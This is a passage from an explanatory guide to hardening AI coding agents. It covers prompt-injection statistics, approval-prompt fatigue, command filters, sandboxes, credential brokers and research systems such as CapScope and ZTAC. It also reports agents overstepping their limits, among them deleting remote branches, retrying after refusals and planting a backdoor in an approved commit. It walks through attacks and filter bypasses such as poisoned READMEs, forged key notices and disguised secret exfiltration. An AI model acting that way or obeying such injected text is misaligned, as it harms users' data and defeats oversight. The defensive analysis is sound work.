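Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios using Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, reported in Anthropic's system card for the model, the attack success rate was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) puts the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts, almost the same as its predecessor's. Anthropic chose which results to publish and was comparing itself with a competitor, but the gap is large.

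A low rate for one attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.002, this gives 3% for 15 attempts, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000.

The independence assumption is doubtful. For 15 attempts on Opus 5, the formula predicts a 3% chance of success, and the test found 2%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a longer series for the older Opus 4.5, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Some situations seem to be hard to attack however often somebody tries, while others give way quickly, so the formula overestimates the risk from repeated attempts on the same target.

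The average success rate can also understate the risk, because an attacker who adapts can install the same agent on their own computer, try different texts until one works, and publish only that one. The average is then a poor guide to how often the text that users encounter will succeed.

Even an attack that rarely works can claim victims if enough people are exposed to it. If 1,000 developers open a repository with an attack that works 0.2% of the time, the expected number of victims is two. The actual number could vary widely because text that works on one copy of a model may well work on many others, but this correlation doesn't change the average.

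The tests also measure only a particular kind of attack. A model that ignores almost every injected command may still accept a forged author or run a poisoned test. Opus 4.8 ran the AI Now Institute's harmful program, even though single attacks succeeded against it only 0.5% of the time in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and harness designers are still safer assuming this.

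These figures are already a little old. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (CNA, *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). The newer models may be more resistant, but small agents often use cheaper models or ones that run on the user's own computer. In GitInject, the inexpensive GPT-4o mini followed every attack in the model comparison, wherever the text appeared. An agent that connects directly to the API may also lack the safeguards built into a company's own products. Changing one model name in the script can therefore undo several years of progress in resisting these attacks, with no visible change in how the agent works.

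## Approval prompts and command filters

A harness can ask the user before it acts. If it does, the user can refuse a harmful command whether it comes from a hidden instruction, a forged comment or the model's own mistake. But a "yes" protects the user only if it is informed consent, which means that the user:

- sees the real action, such as the full command or the resolved path;
- understands what it will do;
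- can refuse before it happens;
- approves that action only, and not similar ones later.

Adding an approval prompt to the example agent takes only a few lines before `sh -c "$command"`:

```sh
printf 'Run this command?\n%s\n[y/N] ' \
  "$(printf '%s' "$command" | cat -v)" > /dev/tty
read -r answer < /dev/tty
[ "$answer" = y ] || exit 1
```

`cat -v` makes control characters visible, so the command can't change what the terminal displays. The script reads the answer from the user's terminal and stops unless the answer is `y`. The user therefore sees the whole command, can refuse it before it runs, and approves it once. They may still not understand what it will do. For example, `make clean` doesn't show which files the `Makefile` will delete, and `pytest` runs whatever the project's tests contain.

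Showing a diff works better for file edits, because the removed and added lines show most of what the edit does. The prompt also has to show the file's real location, which some assistants in the GhostApproval tests didn't do. A long diff takes minutes to read, and the user may still not realize that a later build will run the new lines.

A standing permission lets the user approve a pattern such as `Bash(python:*)` once, and the model later supplies whatever follows `python`. Saving the exact command permits less, but that command can have a different effect when it runs again, and the saved copy may contain a password.

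An undo button that appears after the write gives the user no chance to refuse. It can restore the old file, but if another program has already run the new one, undo can't reverse what that program did.

| Design | Sees the real action | Understands the effect | Can refuse first | Approves only that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on a command | Sees its text | For simple commands | Yes | Yes |
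| Displayed difference | Yes, with the resolved path | Usually, for short edits | Yes, if the harness waits | Yes |
| Standing permission | Only the first time | Rarely | Only the first time | No |
| Undo after the write | Yes | Usually, for short edits | No | Yes |

The scope of a refusal can also be unclear. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. A user may want to forbid one command that reads a password file, or every action that needs the password, but most prompts have a single button for both. The example agent avoids this problem by stopping altogether after a refusal, which is safe but inconvenient.

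### How people answer prompts

Users approve almost all approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently read some requests, although people often reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

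To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, described below, blocked 89% of the same commands.

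Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so a developer working on a live server would probably take more care. The drop after 50 prompts looks like fatigue, but testers who reached that point may also have differed from the others.

In the independent study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants with no software background supervised a simulated assistant that handled everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who answered a prompt for every action approved 40.3% of these seven on average. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they had only 18 prompts to answer. An automated reviewer let through about 46% of the seven, so it had no clear advantage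 over people here.

A third group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead. The rules caused few of these failures. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Showing people fewer prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that they will read them more carefully.

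In the survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 107 developers answered the questions about permissions. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures are probably worse.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high among careful code reviewers (61%). Among all respondents, the share for individual types of action ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

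Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, so more training about the dangers is unlikely to fix the problem alone. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful with four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people decide better when they have something concrete to check.

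### An hour of prompts

Suppose the example agent takes a step every 30 seconds and half of its steps need approval. It then produces 60 prompts an hour, so reviewing each one for a minute would take the whole hour. If the user has ten minutes an hour for approvals, each prompt gets ten seconds, which is enough to read a short command but not to open the script it runs.

A user who approves 97% of prompts refuses about two of the 60. After 50 minutes, the user has answered 50 prompts. Beyond that number, Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in 20.

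One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". That rate would mean 360 approval prompts an hour, and someone who spent ten minutes of that hour reviewing them would have less than two seconds for each.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At an illustrative rate of 60 prompts an hour, they would see 1,200 a week, or 240 per working day. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that prompts present developers with "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day.

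If the harness prompted only for the three actions hardest to undo, the user could spend more than three minutes on each in the same ten minutes. Yan's results show that people might not use the extra time well, but at ten seconds per prompt they can't choose to review more carefully. The other 57 actions would need another protection, such as a snapshot.

### The debate over running without prompts

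Zechner calls the security measures in other coding agents "mostly security theater". He argues that once an agent can write and run code, it can get around checks on individual actions. Cutting off its network access would stop it from leaking data but would make it mostly useless, and a list of approved websites can be worked around. He also says everybody turns approval prompts off anyway to get work done. He says anyone uncomfortable with pi's lack of checks should run it in a container, which isolates programs from the rest of the machine, or use another tool.

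The claim that agents can get around checks is strong when an attacker is steering the agent. It is much weaker for mistakes, because an agent that has confused two folders isn't trying to hide a deletion. Approval prompts would be more than security theater if they prevented a good share of accidental losses in ordinary use, but nobody seems to have measured this directly.

Zechner exaggerates when he says everybody skips the prompts, but many users do. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Almost half of active command-line users (49.5%) had also created a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so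 the share of users who had in effect let the agent run any code without asking could be about a quarter or about half.

Willison accepts that running a coding agent without approval prompts is dangerous, but says it is "also key to getting the most productive results". An agent often solves a problem by trying one approach after another, and it loses much of this advantage if it has to wait for a person each time. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automatic mode complete about 25% more pull requests. This supports Willison's view, but the people who adopt a new mode may already be more active than those who don't.

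Willison prefers to run the agent in a sandbox or on someone else's computer, where it can do less harm. He thinks most people do neither and accept the risk.

Users who turn prompts off may still be watching the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Interruptions can stop an agent from working for an hour on the wrong approach, but they are less useful against a command that deletes a folder in a second.

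Large vendors have kept prompts and added automated review. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the agents often force users to choose between frequent prompts and a model that reviews actions with little transparency or user control. None of the 21 research proposals they surveyed fully combined little work for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement by ordinary code.

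Claude Code has moved furthest toward automated review. Its auto mode became the default on some plans in August 2026, and by 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Claude Code still starts in manual mode when a script runs it with `claude -p`, so the author of a small tool built on it can't assume that automated review is on.

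Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project without further review. For most other actions, including shell commands, a second model approves or blocks each one. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text of files and web pages. This makes it harder for the agent to mislead the second model and keeps hostile text in a file from reaching it directly. If the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

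The argument for this design is that the reviewer makes better decisions than a typical user who clicks through prompts. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

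In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize overwriting the history of a shared repository, and neither does the user's approval of a similar action an hour earlier. Automated review can therefore fail as a standing permission does, by applying one approval to a different action.

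Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and another model graded the sessions.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 prompt injection attempts against auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without the reviewer, the success rate against the same generation of Claude models was only 0.09%, so most of the protection in that test came from the models.

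The case for auto mode would be much weaker if developers working on their own projects catch far more harmful actions than Anthropic's testers did, or if the reviewer misses many more in ordinary use than in the tests. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully, and that it doesn't replace human review of high-stakes changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running it in an isolated environment.

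### Why a command's text is a poor guide

Many agents use a filter to reduce the number of approval prompts. An allowlist names the commands that the agent may run without asking, and a denylist names those it may not run. The patterns that Willison's small agent accepts, such as `git diff*`, form an allowlist.

The weakness of both is that a shell interprets a command's text before it runs anything. It replaces variables with their values, turns wildcards into lists of files and runs any commands nested inside the line. Consider this one:

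```sh
rm -r "$BUILD_DIR"
```

The text of a command that uses `BUILD_DIR` is the same whether the variable holds the name of a folder of old output or the user's home directory. One line can also contain several commands, so a filter that checks only the start of the line leaves the rest unchecked. A more careful filter can split the line into its parts as a shell would, but it then has to follow exactly the same rules as the shell that will run the command and know the value of every variable when it runs.

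Even if the filter interprets the line correctly, it may permit programs with wide powers, such as `pytest`. The seemingly harmless `git diff` displays changes, but git's settings can make it start another program to do so. To write a safe allowlist, the author has to know everything each program on it can do, including what its settings can change.

A denylist must cover every way to cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Blocking `rm` doesn't prevent deletion by `git clean`, a build script or a line of Python. A June 2026 survey found that the command filters in ten of eleven open-source agents were insufficient.

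Many of the rules developers care about also can't be written as patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules in `CLAUDE.md` files with Claude Code's built-in permission settings. An automatic classifier estimated that the settings could enforce 16.6% of the rules, but a check against human judgments showed that this was too high. Permission patterns check only things like command names and paths, so they can't enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets", which depends on a file's contents.

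Anthropic's reviewer is meant to judge what a command would do. It treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer looks at the script. Auto mode also sets aside standing rules known to allow arbitrary code, although Anthropic says its list of such rules will "inevitably be incomplete".

A small agent can avoid most of this by not accepting commands from the model at all. The author writes a short menu, and the model's reply contains only the name of an action:

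```sh
action=$(printf '%s' "$text" | jq -r '.action // empty')
case "$action" in
  "")     ;;
  test)   output=$(pytest 2>&1) ;;
  status) output=$(git status --short 2>&1) ;;
  *)      echo "Unknown action" >&2; exit 1 ;;
esac
```

These lines replace the ones that ran `$command`, so the shell no longer interprets any text from the model's reply. The tests can still run code the agent has just edited. The agent can't install packages or try unfamiliar tools, which will be too restrictive for some tasks.

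### Where prompts and filters still help

Filters are useful against honest mistakes because nobody is trying to get around them. Anthropic's internal log includes a case where an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches on a remote server. In a related example, a user asks for old branches to be "cleaned up" and may mean only the local copies. A filter that asks for approval before any remote deletion would catch this kind of mistake, and the user would have to answer only one prompt. A short list that also covers `git reset --hard`, `git clean` and recursive deletion would catch many of the accidents described earlier, as long as the agent uses those commands in their plain form.

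Prompts are most useful for a few actions that the user can't easily undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, publishing a package, spending money or changing a live database. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should say whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it. In their survey, 76.6% said they already check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. For a deletion, the prompt could look like this:

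```text
Delete 214 files in /home/ana/shop/output?
Git has no copy of 2 of them:
  results-may.csv
  results-june.csv
These 2 files can't be recovered.
Type "delete 214" to continue:
```

This prompt describes the effect in terms the user can judge, and typing a phrase is harder to do by habit than pressing `y`. The harness can produce such a prompt only if deletion is a separate tool that takes a path. It can then resolve the path, count the files and check which ones git has stored. If the agent also has a shell, it can delete the files with `rm` without triggering the prompt, so something outside the harness has to block that.

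## Confinement: sandboxes, network limits and brokers

Confinement uses the operating system to limit what an agent can do, even if something has misled the model. Every program depends on the operating system to open files, start other programs and reach the network, so the operating system can refuse a command that bypasses the harness's prompts.

Making the model harder to mislead is a separate task. As a rough comparison, the expected loss from a session is

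*p* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the model attempts something harmful and *L* is the damage if it does. Training and warnings in the prompt reduce *p*, while confinement reduces *L*. Nobody knows *p* for an attack that doesn't exist yet, but a user can estimate *L* in advance by listing what the agent can reach. Confinement also works against the model's own mistakes, because the operating system refuses a forbidden action whatever the reason for it.

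### Files, processes and networks

File limits control which paths a process can read or change. On Linux, a program called bubblewrap can start another program with a view of the disk that contains only the folders the user lists. On macOS, a built-in system called Seatbelt leaves the files visible and checks each access against a set of rules, which makes exceptions easier. Commey notes that Landlock, another Linux mechanism, grants access to whole folders and can't exclude a file such as `.env` inside one.

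Process limits control which other programs a process can see, interrupt or start. Without them, a command could interfere with the harness or leave a program running after the session ends.

The strictest network limit blocks all of a process's connections. Claude Code's sandbox comes close to this on Linux, where processes can connect only through a proxy that checks each site's name against a list of permitted sites. According to Anthropic, programs that can't use a proxy, including most database drivers, fail to connect even to permitted sites.

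File and network limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any key it can read, and one that can write anywhere can change a startup file that later runs without network limits.

A container combines these limits. Programs inside it have their own files, process list and network, but they share the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), so a program could exploit a kernel flaw to escape the container. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine provides the strongest separation of the options it compares.

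Users often undo much of this separation by sharing things with the container or virtual machine:

| What the user shares | Usual reason | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| The project folder, with write access | Edits appear in the real project | It can delete uncommitted work and change files that run later outside |
| The home directory | Tools find their settings | It can read most of the user's credentials |
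| A connection to the user's SSH agent | Git can push code | It can log in as the user, although it can't copy the key |
| Docker's control socket, through which programs give Docker orders | The agent can build and start containers | In effect, it controls the host |

Docker, the most common container program, usually runs with administrator rights and carries out any request it receives through the socket in the last row. This surprises many people because the socket looks like an ordinary file.

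### Default limits in Claude Code and Codex

Codex and Claude Code, the two best-known agents, have similar sandboxes with different defaults. The Codex column is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026, and the Claude Code column is based on Anthropic's documentation as of October.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On |
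| Writing | Working directory and a temporary folder | Workspace and temporary folders, or nothing if the folder isn't under version control |
| Reading | Almost the whole computer | Not among the default limits listed |
| Network for commands | No sites at first; new ones need approval | Off; access needs approval |
| Protected paths inside the workspace | Agent settings, editor folders, shell startup files, git hooks and settings | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |

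Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not its file tools, hooks or most extensions. If a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. It may also retry a failed command outside, and a saved approval such as `Bash(curl *)` approves that retry too. A user who wants a firmer limit can put this in `~/.claude/settings.json`:

```json
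{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"] }
  }
}
```

The second setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and the third disables the retry. The last line matters because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect. That line applies only to shell commands, so the user also needs a permission rule for the file-reading tool.

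Codex users can define a profile that denies access to every `.env` file in the workspace. OpenAI's *Permissions* described this feature as a beta in June. On Linux and Windows, Codex looks for matching files before the sandbox starts, so the rule may not cover a `.env` file added later.

### Confining the example agent

If the example agent can run commands, hidden text in a README could lead the model to find passwords and send them to a stranger. Four changes reduce the harm such text can cause.

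The user starts by giving the agent a disposable copy of the project, and keeps a second copy for comparison:

```sh
for d in ../before ../agent-copy; do
  mkdir "$d" && git archive HEAD | tar -x -C "$d"
done
```

This step prevents many accidents, because the user can throw away a damaged copy. But as with the clean copy described earlier, a command can reach everything else on the disk, so the attack in the README still works.

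The next change is to start the agent in a sandbox without the home directory. The agent can then access only the system's programs, its own script and the copy, not the SSH keys, cloud logins, old transcripts or other projects. Starting it with an empty environment also removes the passwords stored in variables. A mistake like the one that deleted GPT-5.6 users' home directories would delete only temporary files and the copy. The script still has the API key and unrestricted network access, so a command could send the key, the source code and any password in a tracked file to the stranger.

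To prevent that, the user removes the sandbox's network access and leaves one opening, a Unix socket (a special file through which programs on the same computer exchange data). A program outside the sandbox listens on the socket and forwards requests only to the model provider's address. The agent can no longer reach the stranger's server. It also can't download packages, so the user has to install them beforehand.

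Any command can still read the API key. The permitted address also serves all the provider's customers, so a request with a different key would send the data to somebody else's account.

Turning the forwarding program into a broker solves both. The agent sends its requests without a key, and the broker adds the user's key. The web server nginx can do this with a short configuration:

```nginx
server {
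  listen unix:/home/ana/.agent-socket/api.sock;
  client_max_body_size 20m;

  location = /v1/messages {
    proxy_pass https://api.example.com;
    proxy_set_header x-api-key "the-real-key";
    proxy_set_header Authorization "";
    proxy_read_timeout 10m;
    proxy_ssl_server_name on;
    proxy_ssl_verify on;
    proxy_ssl_verify_depth 3;
    proxy_ssl_trusted_certificate /etc/ssl/certs/ca-certificates.crt;
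  }
  location / { return 403; }
}
```

The broker overwrites any key the agent supplies, so every request goes to the user's own account. It also refuses every path except the one for messages, so the agent cannot reach files stored at the provider. The configuration belongs outside the folder that holds the socket, because the agent can see that folder.

The request in the agent's script becomes:

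```sh
reply=$(printf '%s' "$body" | curl -sS --fail \
  --unix-socket /broker/api.sock \
  -H "content-type: application/json" -d @- \
  http://localhost/v1/messages) || exit 1
```

On Linux, the user can then start the confined agent like this, although the list of system folders varies between distributions:

```sh
bwrap --unshare-all --new-session --die-with-parent \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/bin /bin \
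  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
  --ro-bind "$HOME/bin/agent.sh" /agent.sh \
  --ro-bind "$HOME/.agent-socket" /broker \
  --bind ../agent-copy /work --chdir /work \
  --clearenv --setenv PATH /usr/bin --setenv HOME /tmp \
  --setenv ALLOW_COMMANDS 1 \
  sh /agent.sh "add a verbose option to the parser"
```

`--unshare-all` removes the network and hides other processes. `--ro-bind` makes a folder or file readable, and `--bind` makes one writable. `--new-session` disconnects the agent from the user's terminal, so the approval prompt from the last section no longer works. The broker would have to prompt the user instead.

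A command can no longer steal the key, but it can use the socket to run up charges, so the spending cap is still necessary. It could also send a request that turns on the provider's own web tools, and the provider's servers would then make the connection the sandbox forbids. The nginx configuration checks only the path, but a broker that reads the whole request could reject those tools and limit the number of requests.

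The agent can also leave harmful code in its copy. The user should review the changes before moving them to the real project:

```sh
diff -ruN --no-dereference ../before ../agent-copy
```

This is safer than running `git status` in the copy, because git reads settings from the folder it runs in and the agent may have written them.

Confining only the commands is simpler. The harness runs normally and starts each command with `bwrap`, without the socket. Commands then have no connection, and their output reaches the provider only through the harness. The user has to trust the harness, which holds the key and still needs the path checks described earlier. That is reasonable for a 40-line script the user has read, but less so for a large product.

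Brokers can also protect other credentials. In Claude Code, a user can mask a GitHub token so that commands receive a placeholder, and a proxy inserts the real token only in requests to sites the user has listed. Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies, then removes the secrets before the agent starts. Removing a secret protects it better than masking it, because an agent can still use a masked token.

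### Separate permissions for each agent

The sandbox above gives everything inside it the same permissions. CapScope, which Bouras and colleagues built on pi, divides permissions between agents working on parts of the same task.

Before any agent opens a file, a model reads the user's request and the project's file names and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and sets it as the upper limit on permissions for the session. When the main agent delegates work, the harness gives the second agent only the permissions needed for its part.

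Each permission is a capability, written Cap[*e*, *φ*]. Here *e* is an effect (reading, writing or executing), and *φ* is a test of the arguments, such as whether a path lies below `src/`. The harness carries out a tool call only if the agent that made it holds a capability with the right effect whose test accepts the arguments. An agent can pass on a narrower capability Cap[*e*, *φ*′] only if

*φ*′(*a*) ⇒ *φ*(*a*) for every argument *a*.

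The model can ask for more, but the permissions are stored outside its context, so text in a repository can't change them.

For example, one agent runs the tests and another repairs the code. The test output includes a false notice that a signing key has changed, with an instruction to put a new one in a source file. A policy for the whole task has to allow writes to source files because the second agent needs them to repair the code. Under CapScope, the agent that reads the notice can run tests but can't write files.

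The evaluation tested each of four permission systems on five small Python repairs, with five places for the hidden instruction and three attempts at each combination. This gives 75 runs per system, or 300 in total.

| Permissions | Runs with the attacker's action | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
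| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because the attacks used ordinary project operations. With CapScope, the model was no more resistant to the attacks and still requested the attacker's action in 34 of 75 runs, but the harness usually blocked it. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`.

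CapScope more than doubled the mean time, partly because the model often repeated requests after a refusal. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, but the median was much lower, at 208 seconds. Two of the seven failed repairs failed because the predicted permissions were too narrow. In two others, an agent without write access found the right fix, but the workflow didn't pass it to an agent that could write. The other three had passing tests but ran out of time.

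The difference between 33 and 3 is too large to put down to chance, but the evidence covers only one inexpensive model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, on very small tasks. The same attacks ran against all four systems, so the test doesn't show how CapScope would perform against an attacker who targeted its delegation step. Bouras and colleagues also state that CapScope doesn't protect confidentiality and still needs a sandbox. A permitted `grep` can read files outside the project, and a permitted `pytest` runs the project's code.

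A small agent usually does everything in one session, so the agent that reads the poisoned output also has permission to write files. The third row of the table is therefore the closest comparison. To get the full benefit, the author would have to run the tests and the edits in separate sessions with different permissions.

### A broker for every action

The example agent's broker handles only requests to the model. In Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), which Commey built for macOS, the agent runs in a sandbox, or cell, where it can't open the project's files, connect to the network or start a program itself. To do any of these, it has to send a signed request to a broker.

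The broker identifies the file, program or address a request refers to and bases its decision on that object rather than on its name. It allows the action, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. Any program the broker starts runs in another sandbox built from the same rules and cannot use the network or start other programs.

An approval works once, expires after ten minutes and becomes invalid if the approved object changes. In an early version, a test agent prepared a typo fix, got approval to commit it and then added a backdoor to the same commit. The broker now compares the prepared changes with those the reviewer approved.

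Commey tested ZTAC and simpler setups with 74 scripted attacks. Each test checked whether the attack had achieved its goal, such as changing a file or delivering a planted secret, instead of relying on the broker's reply. The suite also included 46 ordinary operations and seven longer workflows.

| Setup | Successful attacks (of 74) | Attacks held for review | Operations completed (of 46) | Workflows completed (of 7) |
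|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist with a command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC's broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The fourth row shows why the agent itself needs a sandbox. Without one, it could ignore the broker, read the SSH key and edit the approval file to approve its own commit.

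The gap between 56 successful attacks against the command sandbox and two against ZTAC somewhat overstates ZTAC's advantage over ordinary sandboxes. Eleven of the attacks targeted signed requests and approvals, which the simpler setups don't have, so all 11 counted as successes against them. Another ten came directly from the agent's own process, which a command sandbox doesn't cover. Without these two groups, 35 of the remaining 53 attacks still succeeded against the command sandbox, compared with two against ZTAC. All eight attacks that left a file for another program to run later got past the command sandbox, while ZTAC blocked three and held five.

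The 14 attacks held for review could still succeed. If the reviewer approved everything, as many as 16 attacks in total could succeed, and people do approve most requests. However, the broker requested approval only eight times during the 46 ordinary operations, and each request named the real file.

ZTAC's main drawback is that many common development tools don't work in it. The three failed workflows needed a Python virtual environment, a build that starts other programs, and the command `git commit -a`. Speed is a smaller problem. A request that does nothing takes about 4 milliseconds, and starting Python takes 26 milliseconds instead of 8.

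These results come from one person who built both the system and the attacks, and tested them on one Mac with one small project. The "command sandbox" in the table imitates those in commercial agents and is not the actual sandbox from Claude Code or Codex. Scripts made the requests, so nobody has yet measured how well a real coding agent would work when ZTAC refuses its requests. Commey reports that extending the attack suite kept revealing new gaps, and there are probably more.

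### The address that has to stay open

Both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC sent a secret to an address the policy permitted. The broker searched outgoing requests for text that looked like a key, but changing the secret's form was enough to get past this check, as it was with the redaction filters described earlier.

An agent that uses a hosted model always has at least one such address. In the example agent, the broker has to forward source code to the provider and can't reliably identify which parts the model needs. According to Anthropic's documentation, isolation doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model.

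Zechner concludes that limits on an agent are hardly worth having, because lists of permitted sites can be bypassed and he considers an agent without network access mostly useless. He writes that since nobody can solve the problem, "pi just gives in".

Confinement is still useful because it limits how much an agent can leak and who can receive it, although he is right that it can't guarantee secrecy while an address stays open, and ZTAC's two failures support him. Without limits, the README attack could send every readable file on the computer to anyone. All four changes together would reduce that to one copy of the project, sent to the user's own account with the provider, which already receives much of that code.

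A coding agent can often remain useful when its commands have no network access. The harness has to reach the model, but the commands often don't need a connection. Codex runs them offline by default, and its cloud version downloads dependencies first and then normally works offline. Tasks that need live documentation or an outside service are harder to do this way.

Zechner's argument also concerns leaks, but an agent can do serious harm without sending any data. A sandbox that hides the home directory prevents an agent from deleting it, regardless of which network addresses the agent can reach.

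His argument is strongest when strangers can have accounts on the permitted site. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leak, and that its proxy normally relies on the site name a command gives without inspecting the encrypted traffic. OpenAI says that in its own work it lets Codex reach expected sites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

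Confinement helps least when the user wants to keep code from the provider, because a sandbox can't hide code from a hosted model that has to work on it. The user can send less code, rely on the provider's retention terms or run a model locally.

For other secrets, Commey suggests that no cell should hold both private data and an exit, which breaks up what Willison calls the lethal trifecta. A user of the example agent could do this with two sessions. The first has web access and an empty folder, and writes notes on using an unfamiliar library. The user reads the notes and then gives them to the second session, which has the code but can reach only the model. A hostile web page could still put bad advice in the notes, but the session that reads the page has no private files to leak.
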